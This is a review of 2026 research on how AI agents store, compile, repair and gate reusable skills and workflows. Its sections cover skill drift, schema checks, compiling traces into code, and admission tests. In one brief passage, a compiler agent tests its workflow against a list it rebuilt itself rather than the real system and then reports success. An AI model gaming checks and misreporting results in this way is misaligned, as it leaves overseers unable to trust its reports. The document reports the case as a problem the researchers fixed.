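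SkillGuard, which Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, separates these cases before it checks anything. It first searches the skill for 15 kinds of pattern, including web addresses, version limits and configuration names. A language model then turns these mentions, and any assumptions the patterns missed, into records of the form

c = (t, r, v, e)

where t is the type of assumption, r is its role, v is the value to check and e is the passage it came from. The role is either *operational*, meaning the skill relies on the value, or *incidental*. SkillGuard compares only the operational values with a list of known changes or with live sources such as package registries. When one no longer holds, it gives a model the failed record, with the old and new values where it has them, and asks for a repair.

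With the filter, SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 test cases in which nothing relevant had changed, while a monitor that checked every mention had a false-alarm rate of 40%. But SkillGuard missed a fair amount of real drift, catching 76% of known changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. In a live scan of 49 real skills, it flagged 14 and was right about at least 12, but missed 10 of the 22 that had drifted.

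A live scan would probably miss the version rule in June, because Plotlib 1.9 would still be in the registry and no public source would record that the developers had ported their project to version 2.

In the paper's repair tests, a model that was told only that a skill was stale repaired 2 of 20 skills in one round (10%). When it was given the failed contract, it repaired 25 of 32 (78%). A repair counted as a success only if the skill contained every required new value and no longer contained the old one. A model that knew only that something was stale would have had to guess or remember the new value, so part of the gap probably reflects missing information.

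Two other comparisons support this reading. A plain description of the change led to 12 successful repairs out of 20. Self-refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work, reached 16 out of 20 over three rounds. Neither result differed significantly from the 78%. Naming the broken assumption clearly helps, but the experiment can't show that a formal record works better than a sentence stating the same change.

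The success test is literal, so it can reject good repairs and accept bad ones. It rejects a good repair that keeps the old value in a warning, such as "don't go back to 1.9". On a set of 174 cases, a type-aware checker accepted 168 and the literal one accepted 165; all three extra acceptances were dependency updates. Accepting a bad repair is the more worrying error. For example, the literal test would accept a repair that replaced "1.9" with "2.3" in the install command but left in place a function call that version 2 no longer supports.

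Some drift also can't be fixed by changing a value. SkillGuard repaired none of the three skills whose login method had changed, and only two of the five whose schema had changed. These samples are tiny, but the login failures make sense because a new login method usually requires new steps.

### From dollars to cents

Evidence on model output suggests that typed knowledge isn't necessarily safe, because a record can match its schema and still contain errors. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extract fields from invented invoices and complaints. Of the 1,194 records that matched the schema, 642 scored below 0.99 for accuracy. That threshold is strict enough for one wrong field to fail a record, the scoring was automatic, and newer models would probably do better.

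Forcing a model to follow a schema ensures that its tool calls are correctly formatted, but not that they are correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the share of correctly formatted calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already formatted their calls correctly, and the schema changed nothing for them.

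The tools that a stored skill calls can also change after someone has tested the skill. Suppose an agent has a skill for refunding customers. It calls a payment service with an order number and an amount in dollars, so the amount for a $50 refund is 50.

If the service renames the required field "amount" to "refund_amount", the old call lacks a required field and fails. Schemas handle this kind of change best. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes a validator that returns the exact errors and the tool's current field names to the model so it can correct the call.

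Even after a field is renamed, a call that uses the old name can pass validation if the new field is optional and the schema accepts undeclared fields, as JSON schemas do unless set otherwise. The service may then ignore the old "amount" field and apply a default, such as refunding the whole order.

Now suppose the service keeps "amount" as a numeric field but starts to interpret it as cents. The skill sends 50, the schema accepts it, and the customer receives fifty cents. The service returns 50 as the refunded amount, which matches the output schema. A postcondition that the refunded amount equals the requested amount also passes, because both values are 50.

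In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) write [S] for the set of values that a schema S accepts. A new schema S′ is *backward compatible* if [S] ⊆ [S′], so that every old call is still valid. If a tool's amounts change from dollars to cents but its schema stays the same, S and S′ accept the same values, and comparing them does not reveal the change. In a staged test, Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behaviour without changing its schema. Every rule they tried let the change through, including one that required fresh approval after any edit to the schema.

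A type check establishes that a value belongs to a set that some program is written to handle. This stops malformed data early and close to its source. It doesn't establish that the value is true or current, or that the sender and the receiver mean the same thing by it. For example, the record that permits only version 1 of plotlib still passes its type check in June, as it did in March.

More informative types can help catch some of these errors. If the field is called "amount_dollars", a switch to cents should come with a new name, and the old call will then fail. But this works only if the service's developers rename the field when they change its meaning. A contract could also reject refunds below one dollar, which would catch the fifty-cent refund but not a $500 refund that arrives as $5.

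The best check compares the result with something outside the exchange. The developers could refund a known sum to a test account and read its balance, as one of the behavioural tests a skill must pass before it enters the library. They would also need to repeat the test from time to time, since the service could later switch to cents.

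## How agents turn experience into tools and workflows

An agent that has worked out how to do a task can save the code and call it next time. Systems have done this since 2023. More recent research is mostly about which parts of a task to hard-code, which to leave to a model, and when to revise that choice.

### Voyager and LATM

Voyager was an agent that played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 picked a goal a little beyond what the agent had already achieved, such as making an iron pickaxe, and wrote a short program to reach it. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any errors and the game's new state, which GPT-4 used to revise the program. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the agent had reached the goal. If it had, the harness stored the program with a description of what the program did, so that later programs could find and call it. Voyager collected 3.3 times as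 many different items as the best earlier agent.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) calls Voyager's stored skills "verified", while *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) calls them "unverified". Both descriptions are partly right, because the programs did run in the game, but only a model judged whether they had worked. A mistaken judgement does little harm in Minecraft, but a model's judgement alone would be a poor basis for trusting code that moves money.

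"Large Language Models as Tool Makers" (LATM) separated writing a tool from using it. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from a few worked examples of a task and tested it on a few more. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then handled new cases by calling the function. On a set of reasoning tasks, this was about as accurate as using GPT-4 throughout and cost much less, since GPT-4 was needed only once per type of task.

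Later systems took both ideas further. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) presents ToolMaker, which writes tools from the code repositories that accompany research papers. ToolMaker completed 12 of 15 tasks correctly, while OpenHands, a general coding agent, completed 3. Almost half of OpenHands' tools never ran because their installation scripts crashed.

*FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) keeps a growing library of skills, like Voyager's, but uses each skill in one of two ways. The agent runs the skill directly if it fits the new task and passes its checks. Otherwise, the model may read it as guidance for writing a new workflow. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FlowEvo succeeded on 85.6% of tasks and the best rival method on 59.2%, both using the older GPT-4o-mini model. FlowEvo also used about a third as many tokens.

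### Compiling a written procedure into tools

LATM's division of labour is now in commercial use. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on the loading dock of an Amazon warehouse, such as when a blocked conveyor leaves robots idle. The agent follows a written decision tree with 44 questions and 19 possible actions. A typical question is whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. The agent used to answer each question by writing new code to query the warehouse's data, which took 10 to 20 model calls.

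Most of that code was the same every time, so the team built a pipeline that writes one tool per question in advance:

1. A data-collecting agent answers the question for three past cases by querying the live systems. The harness records its code, the data it received and whether its answer was right.
2. A second model reads the question, its place in the decision tree and these records, and writes a function. The function returns true, false or "no data", along with the measured value, the threshold and a short explanation.
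3. The harness runs the function on a set of training cases with known answers. A model diagnoses any failures and the tool-making model rewrites the function, for up to three rounds. The pipeline keeps the version that passes the most cases.
4. In production, the agent calls the tool, and the harness logs the tool's version, inputs and outputs. If the tool is missing or raises an error, the agent goes back to writing code for that one question.

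The first step helps because written procedures leave out details that a person would look up, such as the names of data fields and what to do about missing values. The team counted a tool as correct only if it gave the right answer on every held-out case. The pipeline produced a correct tool 75.7% of the time from the written procedure alone. Adding the recorded runs raised this to 84.9%, adding testing and repair instead raised it to 89.3%, and using both raised it to 94.5%. Most of the failed tools were wrong on only one to three of roughly 200 cases.

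In production, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. The main agent was still passing each question to a helper agent, which had made sense when every answer took a long coding session. In a controlled test, letting the main agent call the tools directly cut the median by a further 62%.

On 1,500 past alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Errors were already rare, so speed seems to be the larger gain. Some of the earlier errors happened because the agent replaced the measurement in the procedure with a similar one, and a fixed tool uses the same measurement on every run.

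The pipeline had unusually good tests. Experts had spelled out the logic of every question, and the team had turned that logic into a program that labelled thousands of old cases. The program couldn't serve as the tool library, because it read complete historical records and the live data has gaps. Few companies will have a labelling program like this, but they may not need one. In a run with Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool-maker, five labelled cases per question were enough to reach 91.8%.

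Repairing code against tests can also make it worse. One question asks for a five-minute average of how full a conveyor belt is. The first version of the tool was nearly right, but it mishandled readings at the exact start of the five minutes and failed six tests. By the second round of repairs, the tool failed fewer tests but was averaging over ten minutes, which no longer followed the procedure. When the team clarified the ambiguous original wording and added test cases for three other troublesome questions, the success rate rose to 99.9%, again with Opus.

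### Compiling recorded runs into a workflow

Often nobody has written the procedure down, and the only record of it is what an agent did. A *trace* is a log of one run, with the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. García-Carrasco and colleagues turn a set of successful traces into a workflow that runs without the agent. They sort its steps into three types:

- EXECUTE steps run code, either to call an app or to compute a value.
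- DECIDE steps ask a model one question with a bounded answer, usually a choice from a list.
- GENERATE steps let a model write anything that fits a schema.

For the request "Move my wake-up phone alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest", code can list the alarms, compute the new time, set it and switch the others off. Determining which kind of alarm the user means, and whether to move it earlier or later, requires some understanding of the sentence. Each of these questions has two possible answers in this set of tasks, so each can be a DECIDE step. A GENERATE step could write an explanation for the user if no alarm matched.

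The workflow fixes the order of its steps. A program called the engine follows the workflow and rejects any choice that isn't listed for the current step. Free text from a GENERATE step can never determine which step comes next.

A compiler agent builds the workflow from the traces, a specification of the format and a short document on how other software will call the result. It receives no description of the task. It writes the steps and runs them in a copy of the apps that contains only the traced cases, then compares the changes with those in the traces and repairs the workflow until they match. In an early attempt, the compiler rebuilt the list of musicians it had seen in the traces, ran the workflow against its own list and reported success. García-Carrasco and colleagues then added a rule that every operation must read or change the real system.

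They tested three kinds of request in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps:

| Request | EXECUTE steps | DECIDE steps | Agent, per 1,000 runs | Workflow, per 1,000 runs | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists of a given genre | 19 | 1 | $2.25 | $0.02 | 50 |
| Move one alarm, disable the rest | 14 | 2 | $1.57 | $0.03 | 41 |
| Remove songs by release year | 13 | 0 | $4.11 | $0.00 | 31 |

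The number of runs needed to break even is

n = C / (a − r)

where C is the cost of the traces and the compilation, a is the agent's cost per run and r is the workflow's. For the songs, C was $0.126 and a was $0.0041, which gives 31 runs. A request that comes up only a few times is cheaper to leave to the agent.

The workflows succeeded on all 30 held-out cases, and the agent succeeded on 29. In the one it failed, the agent changed the right alarms but returned a time where the test expected an empty answer. The median workflow run cost 98 times less than the median agent run and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

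Almost all of the saving came from removing the agent's loop. Using a large general model instead of a small specialised one to answer the DECIDE questions raised the cost about sevenfold, but the total was still a twentieth of the agent's cost. Putting all the traces into a prompt and asking a model to write a new program for each request also solved all 30 cases, but it cost three times as much as the agent because the model had to process the traces again on every run.

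The held-out cases were easier than the term suggests. They had new users, dates and data, but the compiler had already seen every wording of the request in at least one trace, so the workflows might well fail on a new phrasing. With only one trace, the alarm workflow succeeded on 4 of 10 cases and the song workflow on 2 of 10, because a single trace doesn't show which details can vary. With three traces, both workflows succeeded on all 10.

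None of the three main workflows contained a GENERATE step. Five of the twelve workflows that the team compiled from smaller sets of traces had one, in each case to extract a value such as the cutoff year from the request. Other compiled workflows used code for this. So the type of a step depends partly on the compilation, not only on the task.

### When the traces leave a choice open

Traces can also be misleading about which steps depend on each other. One call may follow another because it needs the first call's result, or just because the agent happened to make them in that order. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) accepts a dependency only if the later call uses a value that could have come from nowhere but the earlier call. For example, a payment request depends on the login before it because it uses the access token that the login returned.

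In tests on travel-booking dialogues with known answers, about 93% of the dependencies reported by a simple program applying this rule were correct, compared with about 58% for a method that treats every pair of consecutive calls as a dependency. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because its program had information about which calls shared a value, while the other method used only their order.

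TraceCompiler reduced three recorded requests for money on Venmo, a payment app, from 34 calls to 11. To test the result, El Yadouni and Li rebuilt the workflow from each pair of traces and ran it on the third case. The rebuilt workflows passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient was in the user's phone contacts but not among their Venmo friends. Neither of the other two traces had used the phone contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. The score also depends on handwritten rules that El Yadouni and Li used to read the details of each request, so it doesn't measure the compiler alone.

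For another task, TraceCompiler produced no workflow. The agent had used the songs on a to-do list to change a Spotify playlist, but the logs didn't show whether it had added or removed them. In all three traces, the agent had read the instructions for both adding and removing songs. El Yadouni and Li class these changes as irreversible, and their compiler is meant to stop when the traces leave an irreversible action unclear.

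Here the logs had merged several different playlist operations under one name, so fuller logs might have settled the question. García-Carrasco and colleagues could also let their compiler test its guesses in a copy of the apps. A company may have no such copy of its payment system, and then declining is clearly the better choice. How often a compiler would decline is unknown, because El Yadouni and Li compiled only two of the 56 recurring tasks in their data.

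They also withdrew their claim that the Venmo workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, because they later saw that the phone contacts alone would have worked in all three cases. They write that traces record "which path an agent took, not which would have worked".

### Moving steps into code and back again

A team may not know in advance which steps are stable enough to fix in code. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system that decides this from experience. It handles tens of thousands of incidents a month on a large cloud network, using a playbook for each recurring type of incident. A playbook can take three forms:

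- In an agent-run playbook, the agent investigates freely but needs human approval to change anything.
- In a hybrid playbook, the steps are fixed and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises.
- In a deterministic playbook, ordinary code does everything.

When a new kind of incident occurs, an agent investigates it first. If the investigation succeeds, the system turns it into a playbook by extracting the sequence of tool calls and the conditions the agent acted on, and replacing details such as device names with parameters. The playbook relies more on code as successful runs accumulate, and shifts back towards the agent if something goes wrong.

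In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the playbook code that read the output failed. The system moved the playbook back to hybrid so that a model could read the new format. The playbook became deterministic again after a series of clean runs.

At launch, agents ran almost everything. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were agent-run. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. There was no comparison group, so cheaper models or other improvements could explain part of the drop in cost.

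Malik argues that each move towards code preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and check in advance. This is only partly convincing, because code that contains a mistake repeats it every time. The firmware update was also an easy case, because the code failed visibly. An update that kept the format but changed the units might have gone undetected.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) chooses between code and prose separately for each step of a workflow. The system automates tasks on websites, where a redesign can move or rename a button. Each step has a stated purpose, a prose procedure and sometimes code, with checks to run before and after. The harness tries the code first. If a check fails, a model follows the prose, and if that fails too, the model works from the purpose alone. This lets one step adapt during a run while the others still use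 code.

Such a fallback leaves the stored workflow as it was. Both systems require further evidence before they make a lasting change:

| Change | Progressive crystallization | SKILL.nb |
|---|---|---|
| Save a new procedure | One verified success | Enough similar past runs |
| Move work into code | To hybrid: 10 successes, the same actions in at least 90% of runs, no safety violations and no recent human override. To deterministic: 50 hybrid successes, at least 99% consistent classifications, a rule that covers every input seen so far, and human review | Enough past runs in which the step passed its checks |
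| Return work to a model | A failed run, a safety violation or a failed acceptance test | Enough accepted repairs to the step's code |
| Retire the procedure | No stated rule | A high average cost of repairs |

Malik's numbers are defaults that a team can change. El Hattami and colleagues estimate theirs from old logs, choosing the threshold with the lowest maintenance cost that keeps the estimated rate of harmful changes within a limit. Crossing a threshold only starts a review, and the edited workflow must then pass validation. (How such tests should work in general is a subject of its own.)

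For retirement, SKILL.nb calculates a repair burden between 0 and 1:

ρ = (1/n) Σ min(1, cᵢ / c_ref)

Here n is the number of steps, cᵢ is the number of tokens used for accepted repairs to step i, and c_ref is the number of tokens used for the largest single repair in the old logs. The cap of 1 ensures that one troublesome step can't disqualify a long workflow. In a ten-step workflow, a step that needs constant repair contributes at most 0.1, and the system would probably return that step to prose and keep the rest.

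El Hattami and colleagues tested how well agents' stored workflows work after a real website redesign. Three systems learned on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and then each used what it had learned to attempt the same 180 tasks on version 18. For comparison, each system also started fresh on version 18.

| System | Fresh start | With knowledge from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
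| SKILL.nb | 110 of 180 | 111 of 180 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 of 180 | 70 of 180 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 of 180 | 62 of 180 |

ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory store lessons as text for the model to read. They did worse with old knowledge than with none, as the coding agents did with documentation for the wrong version. Text can also go out of date, and El Hattami and colleagues report that these memories often contained details such as the identifiers of particular buttons. SKILL.nb did no worse with old knowledge than with none, but it gained almost nothing from it.

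A skill can also run without errors and still mislead the agent, a problem that a count of repairs would miss. Ren and colleagues look for this by comparing tasks in which the agent used a skill with similar tasks in which the harness withheld it. If the agent keeps doing worse with the skill, the system suppresses it.

### Keeping the prose but fixing the structure

A workflow can gain some of the reliability of code by having a similar structure, even if a model still carries out individual steps from prose. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) presents ARTIC, a compiler that starts from a procedure written by a domain expert. In one example, the procedure assigns patients to a care programme, and a patient qualifies for complex care with either a high risk score or a recent need for acute treatment. An agent that reads the whole procedure may wrongly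 require both, or may follow the doctor's request for a different programme instead of the medical evidence.

ARTIC turns the procedure into steps that each declare which earlier results they read and what they produce. The step that decides on complex care receives the risk score and the treatment history, but not the doctor's request, so the request can't distract the model. An ordinary program runs the steps in order and chooses which branches to take.

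A model drafts this version, and a program then estimates how demanding each step is. The estimate depends on the number of branches, the amount of text the model must handle, and how much information would have to be kept if the harness shortened a long context. The compiler splits steps that are too demanding, then checks the draft against the original. A program confirms that every input exists on every possible route, and a model compares the two versions piece by piece. The model also invents test cases and works through each one in both versions.

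In one draft, a step checked that a referral existed but not that it came from someone entitled to make one. The error was exposed when the two versions gave different results for an invented referral from someone who wasn't entitled to make it.

Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 workflows in areas such as customer service, dangerous goods and patient intake. They compared it with giving the agent the original prose and with having a coding agent write the workflow as a Python program that could call models.

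| Model running the workflow | Prose | Python program | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 72% | 85% |

On average, the models solved 28 percentage points more cases with ARTIC than from the prose. Part of that gain comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which solved none of the order-fulfilment cases and 9% of the patient-intake cases from the prose, but at least 90% of each with ARTIC. These two workflows account for almost half of its improvement. All three models are fairly cheap, and a stronger model would probably follow the prose better.

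Splitting the demanding steps seems to matter most. In the medical workflow, the full version of ARTIC solved 88% of cases. It solved 80% without the invented test cases, and 48% without both the test cases and the splitting, the same as with the original prose.

The evidence on consistency is thinner, because it comes only from that medical workflow's 25 cases. Six models either all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the cases with ARTIC and on 48% with prose. When one model ran every case ten times, it succeeded all ten times on about 72% of them with ARTIC and 16% with prose. About 37 points of that 56-point gap were already present in single runs, where the success rates were roughly 88% and 51%. The other 19 points or so arose because the prose rate fell more when all ten runs had to succeed.

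ARTIC did badly on one workflow, for warehouse inspections. Qwen3-235B solved 80% of these cases from prose and only 50% with either ARTIC or the Python program. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to steps that need judgement. In another of their workflows, staff are expected to use their experience to tell a typing error in a company's details from an invented name. A compiler can give the model the right facts for such a decision, but the model still has to make it.

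### Choosing between code and prose

Code is cheaper and more repeatable than prose, but less adaptable. El Hattami and colleagues measured this trade-off directly on 258 hard web tasks by removing one part of SKILL.nb at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved | Regressions after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Prose only | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Code only | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| Code and prose, without the checks | 32.6% | 18.6% |

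The mixture of code and prose beat prose alone by only 13 tasks and code alone by only 19. Most of that advantage disappeared without the checks that determine when the harness stops relying on the code, so a team that mixes the two without such checks may gain very little.

An agent's step is a candidate for replacement by code if it always gives the same output for the same input. Jaber and Jaber recorded 560 steps from agents doing routine office tasks, with each input repeated at least once, and in 87.1% of the steps the output was identical every time. Sorting tickets and extracting fields always gave the same result, but summaries did so only 17.5% of the time. These were simple tasks, so the share is probably lower in more varied work. A repeatable step can also be hard to compile. For example, AUTO failed on the field extraction because its methods couldn't produce the structured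 output.

Code that keeps running but gives wrong answers is often a bigger problem than code that breaks. AUTO uses a compiled program only when the wording of a new input is close enough to inputs it has already seen, and otherwise calls the model. In a test on support tickets whose categories changed over time, a loose setting for "close enough" led to wrong labels in 48.9% of the compiled programs' answers, with no error message.

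The Amazon team met both kinds of failure. One data field had a different type in production than in testing. When the agent wrote new code for each run, that code silently worked around the difference. The tool's unchanging code raised the same error on every run, which led the team to the cause. Later, a data source switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. As with the change from dollars to cents, the tool kept running with the wrong scale. A separate agent that reviews the logs detected the shift in values. The tool's consistency helped here too, because a shift is easier to see in the output of a tool that always does the same thing.

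Overall, the evidence favours code for steps that recur dozens of times, have inputs that someone can list, and have failures that a program can detect. If the only obstacle is that the inputs vary in wording, a bounded question to a model is usually enough. Steps that call for judgement are better left in prose, even if that costs more.

In the coding agent's installation workflow, code should look up the permitted version and compare it with the installed one. Choosing among three packages that could do the same job is a bounded decision, while working out why the tests failed needs a model that is free to choose its own steps. If the developers move the permitted-versions file, the lookup script should stop and pass the problem to the model instead of defaulting to the newest release.

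## Proposals, tests and versions

When the lookup script can't find the permitted-versions file, a model can write a replacement in under a minute. The replacement may look in the right place, but it may also install the newest release whenever it can't find the file. Until it passes a test, called the *admission gate*, it is a *candidate*, and later runs should not use it. Once it passes and enters the library, it is an *admitted* artifact.

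Li regards this boundary as the most important in a skill's life cycle. Models can easily produce plausible skills, so the quality of a library depends largely on which ones are admitted. People who write skills seem to spend more effort on writing steps than on adding checks. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) examined 5,628 often-edited skills on GitHub and found that 40% of the changes to their components affected the workflow, while the parts for reliability often received less attention.

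### The record of a skill

The four-part definition by Jiang, Li and colleagues is enough for a skill that never changes. Li adds three fields for skills that do:

Sₜ = ⟨Cₜ, πₜ, Tₜ, Rₜ, φₜ, νₜ, ≺ₜ⟩

| Field | Meaning | For the install skill |
|---|---|---|
| C, applicability | When the skill is relevant | The task adds or updates a package |
| π, body | The instructions or code | "Install plotlib 1.x, then run the tests" |
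| T, termination | When to stop | The tests pass, or no permitted version exists |
| R, interface | Name, inputs and outputs | Takes a package name, returns the installed version |
| φ, edit handle | How to generate a revision | A model may rewrite the text after a failure |
| ν, verification handle | A check that gives a candidate 1 or 0 | Install the package in a copy of the project and run the tests |
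| ≺, supersession | Which version replaces which | Nothing yet, since this is the first version |

The record stores φ and ν separately because an edit can easily make a skill worse. The form of the artifact also affects what these fields can hold.

### One edit, step by step

Li writes the step from one library to the next as

Lₜ₊₁ = Apply(uₜ(τₜ, rₜ), Lₜ)

Here τ is the trigger, r is the signal and u is the resulting list of edits. Each edit pairs an instruction with one of ten operations:

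| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Inserts a skill | Save a new skill for removing unused packages |
| Refine | Changes the content but not the interface | Replace "plotlib 1.x" with "the version in the permitted-versions file" |
| Rewrite | Changes the body and perhaps the interface | Accept a list of packages instead of one |
| Merge | Combines skills | Join the skills for adding and updating packages |
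| Split | Divides a skill | Separate choosing a version from installing it |
| Compose | Chains skills together | Install a package, then check its licence |
| Abstract | Turns a concrete procedure into a template | Turn "install plotlib" into "install any package" |
| Distill | Compresses records of runs into a skill | Write a skill from five successful installations |
| Prune | Removes or quarantines a skill | Withdraw the skill for a package nobody uses |
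| Rerank | Changes how readily a search finds a skill | Put the install skill first for tasks about dependencies |

Almost no system supports all ten. Early ones such as Voyager could mostly just add, so their libraries only grew.

Suppose that in June the install skill still names plotlib 1.x, although the developers have ported the project and the permitted-versions file now lists 2.x. An agent follows the skill and requests 1.9. The edit then goes as follows:

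1. The install tool refuses the request with the error FORBIDDEN_VERSION. The failure is the trigger, and the error message is the signal.
2. The update rule selects one edit: Refine, with the instruction "read the version from the file instead of naming it".
3. A model writes the revised text, which is now a candidate.
4. The harness tries the candidate in two copies of the project, one from March and one from June, each with its own permitted-versions file. The agent has to install 1.9 in the March copy and 2.3 in the June copy, and the project's tests have to pass in both.
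5. If they do, the candidate enters Lₜ₊₁, and the supersession field records that it replaces the first version. If not, Lₜ₊₁ keeps the first version, perhaps with the candidate set aside for review.

A less careful edit would change "1.x" to "2.x". It would work in the June copy but fail in the March one. If the gate tested only on the June copy, it would admit the edit, and the same failure would return when the project moved to version 3.

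### Kinds of gate

The gate in this example replays old situations. There are several other kinds, and each has its own blind spot.

| Gate | For the install skill | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Give the lookup script a sample file and compare its answer with the right one | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Replayed run | Repeat the March installation with the new skill | Situations that have not come up before |
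| Held-out task | Install packages in projects that played no part in writing the skill | Rare failures, unless there are many tasks |
| Model judge | Have a model grade the skill against a list of criteria | Mistakes that sound reasonable, especially to a similar model |

Executable tests are precise but narrow. In the Amazon pipeline, a repaired tool passed more of its tests while averaging over the wrong number of minutes. A model judge can notice that kind of departure from a written procedure, but it can also score a skill highly just because it is well written. Some systems measure a skill's net effect, which Li describes as the failures it repairs together with the new ones it causes. This is sensible for any gate, because an edit that fixes one failure can break tasks that used to succeed.

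*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compares how a library grows with and without gates. In its system, HASP, a skill is a small program with two functions. One determines whether to step in before the agent's next action, and the other changes that action or adds a warning to the context. For example, if an agent is about to answer a question without having read any source, a skill can send it back to search.

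HASP writes new candidate skills from recurring failures, and each candidate must pass two checks. First, the code must parse, run on sample situations without an error and return a well-formed result. A teacher model then scores the candidate's concept, trigger, intervention, executability and usefulness, and the weighted scores give a total between 0 and 1. A candidate that refines an existing category of skill needs 0.60 to pass, and goes back for revision if it scores between 0.42 and 0.60. A candidate that opens a new category needs 0.75, because it adds one more category to choose from on every later question.

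The results on questions that require web searches were:

| Library | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 59.3% |
| Growing, with both gates | 60.3% |
| Growing, with only the code check | 48.8% |
| Growing, with only the teacher's review | 47.2% |
| Growing, with no gate | 36.3% |

Growth with both gates gained one point over no growth, and growth without them lost 23 points. So the gates helped here mainly by preventing damage. The size of the loss may not carry over to a frozen model, because Liu and colleagues also trained the model on runs that the skills had shaped. Bad skills could therefore have harmed the weights as well as the library.

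### Admission on trial

A gate can also let a change in provisionally and watch what happens. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, describe PSN, a Minecraft agent whose skills are programs that call one another. PSN repairs skills after failures, but it is more reluctant to touch those with a good record. The probability that it edits a skill is

P = 0.9 · σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1

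where V is the skill's success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A skill with V = 0 has a 96% chance of an edit and one with V = 1 has a 21% chance. A single odd failure is therefore unlikely to spoil a skill that has worked many times.

PSN also reorganises its library, for instance by merging duplicate skills or moving shared steps into a separate skill. After each change, it measures success on three recent tasks that involve the affected skills. If the success rate has dropped by more than 20%, it reverses the change using a log of inverse operations.

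The rule is rather noisy because, with only three tasks, a single failure lowers the success rate by a third, which is enough to trigger a reversal. Suppose the affected skills succeed 90% of the time and had just succeeded three times in a row. The rule would reverse a harmless change 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and keep a change that lowered the true success rate to 70% 34% of the time (0.7³). A longer window would reduce both kinds of mistake, but if the tasks are real ones, a bad change would stay in use for longer.

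PSN obtained a diamond tool in all six of its runs, and Voyager did so in two of six with the same model. This result is encouraging for PSN's design as a whole, but it can't show how much the reversals contributed. Reversing an edit also doesn't repair anything the agent has already built with the bad version.

### Old versions on disk

To make rollback possible, PSN logs how to undo each change. It is simpler to keep every version on disk and have the harness load only the one marked as current. Admitting a new version moves the mark forward, and withdrawing it moves the mark back, so no one has to reconstruct the earlier text. HASP gives each skill file a version number. Its skill for failed searches is at version 2, and its skill for checking mathematical answers is at version 1. These numbers distinguish the versions, but the harness still needs a rule for which one to run.

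An old version can do harm once a run reads it, and a coding agent can often search the whole project folder. Old versions are therefore safest where neither the agent nor its retrieval index can reach them, such as in the history of a version-control system that the agent has no permission to query.

Tests need versions as well, because they can go out of date like any other stored lesson. If the team had saved the March test as "the installed version must be 1.9", without the March copy of the project, in June the gate would reject the correct skill.

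### Can agents write their own skills?

The case for strict gates would be weaker if agents wrote good skills at the first attempt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillsBench* on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They chose the tasks from 400 submissions and estimated that most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task has its own isolated environment and a fixed set of tests to determine whether the agent passes.

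Skills that contained the answers would invalidate the benchmark, so contributors had to supply expertise that applied to a whole class of problems, drawn from public repositories or their own experience. Automatic checks rejected skills that included expected outputs or commands from the reference solution. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find it.

Across 18 combinations of model and harness, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In three of them, the agent also wrote its own skills using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and then attempted the task with only those skills.

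| Agent | No skills | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Curated skills raised the agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having none. Li, Liu and colleagues identified three causes of the drop from the logs. The agent sometimes never opened the skills it had written, writing them sometimes displaced work on the task, and some skills were confidently worded but wrong, so the agent did worse by following them.

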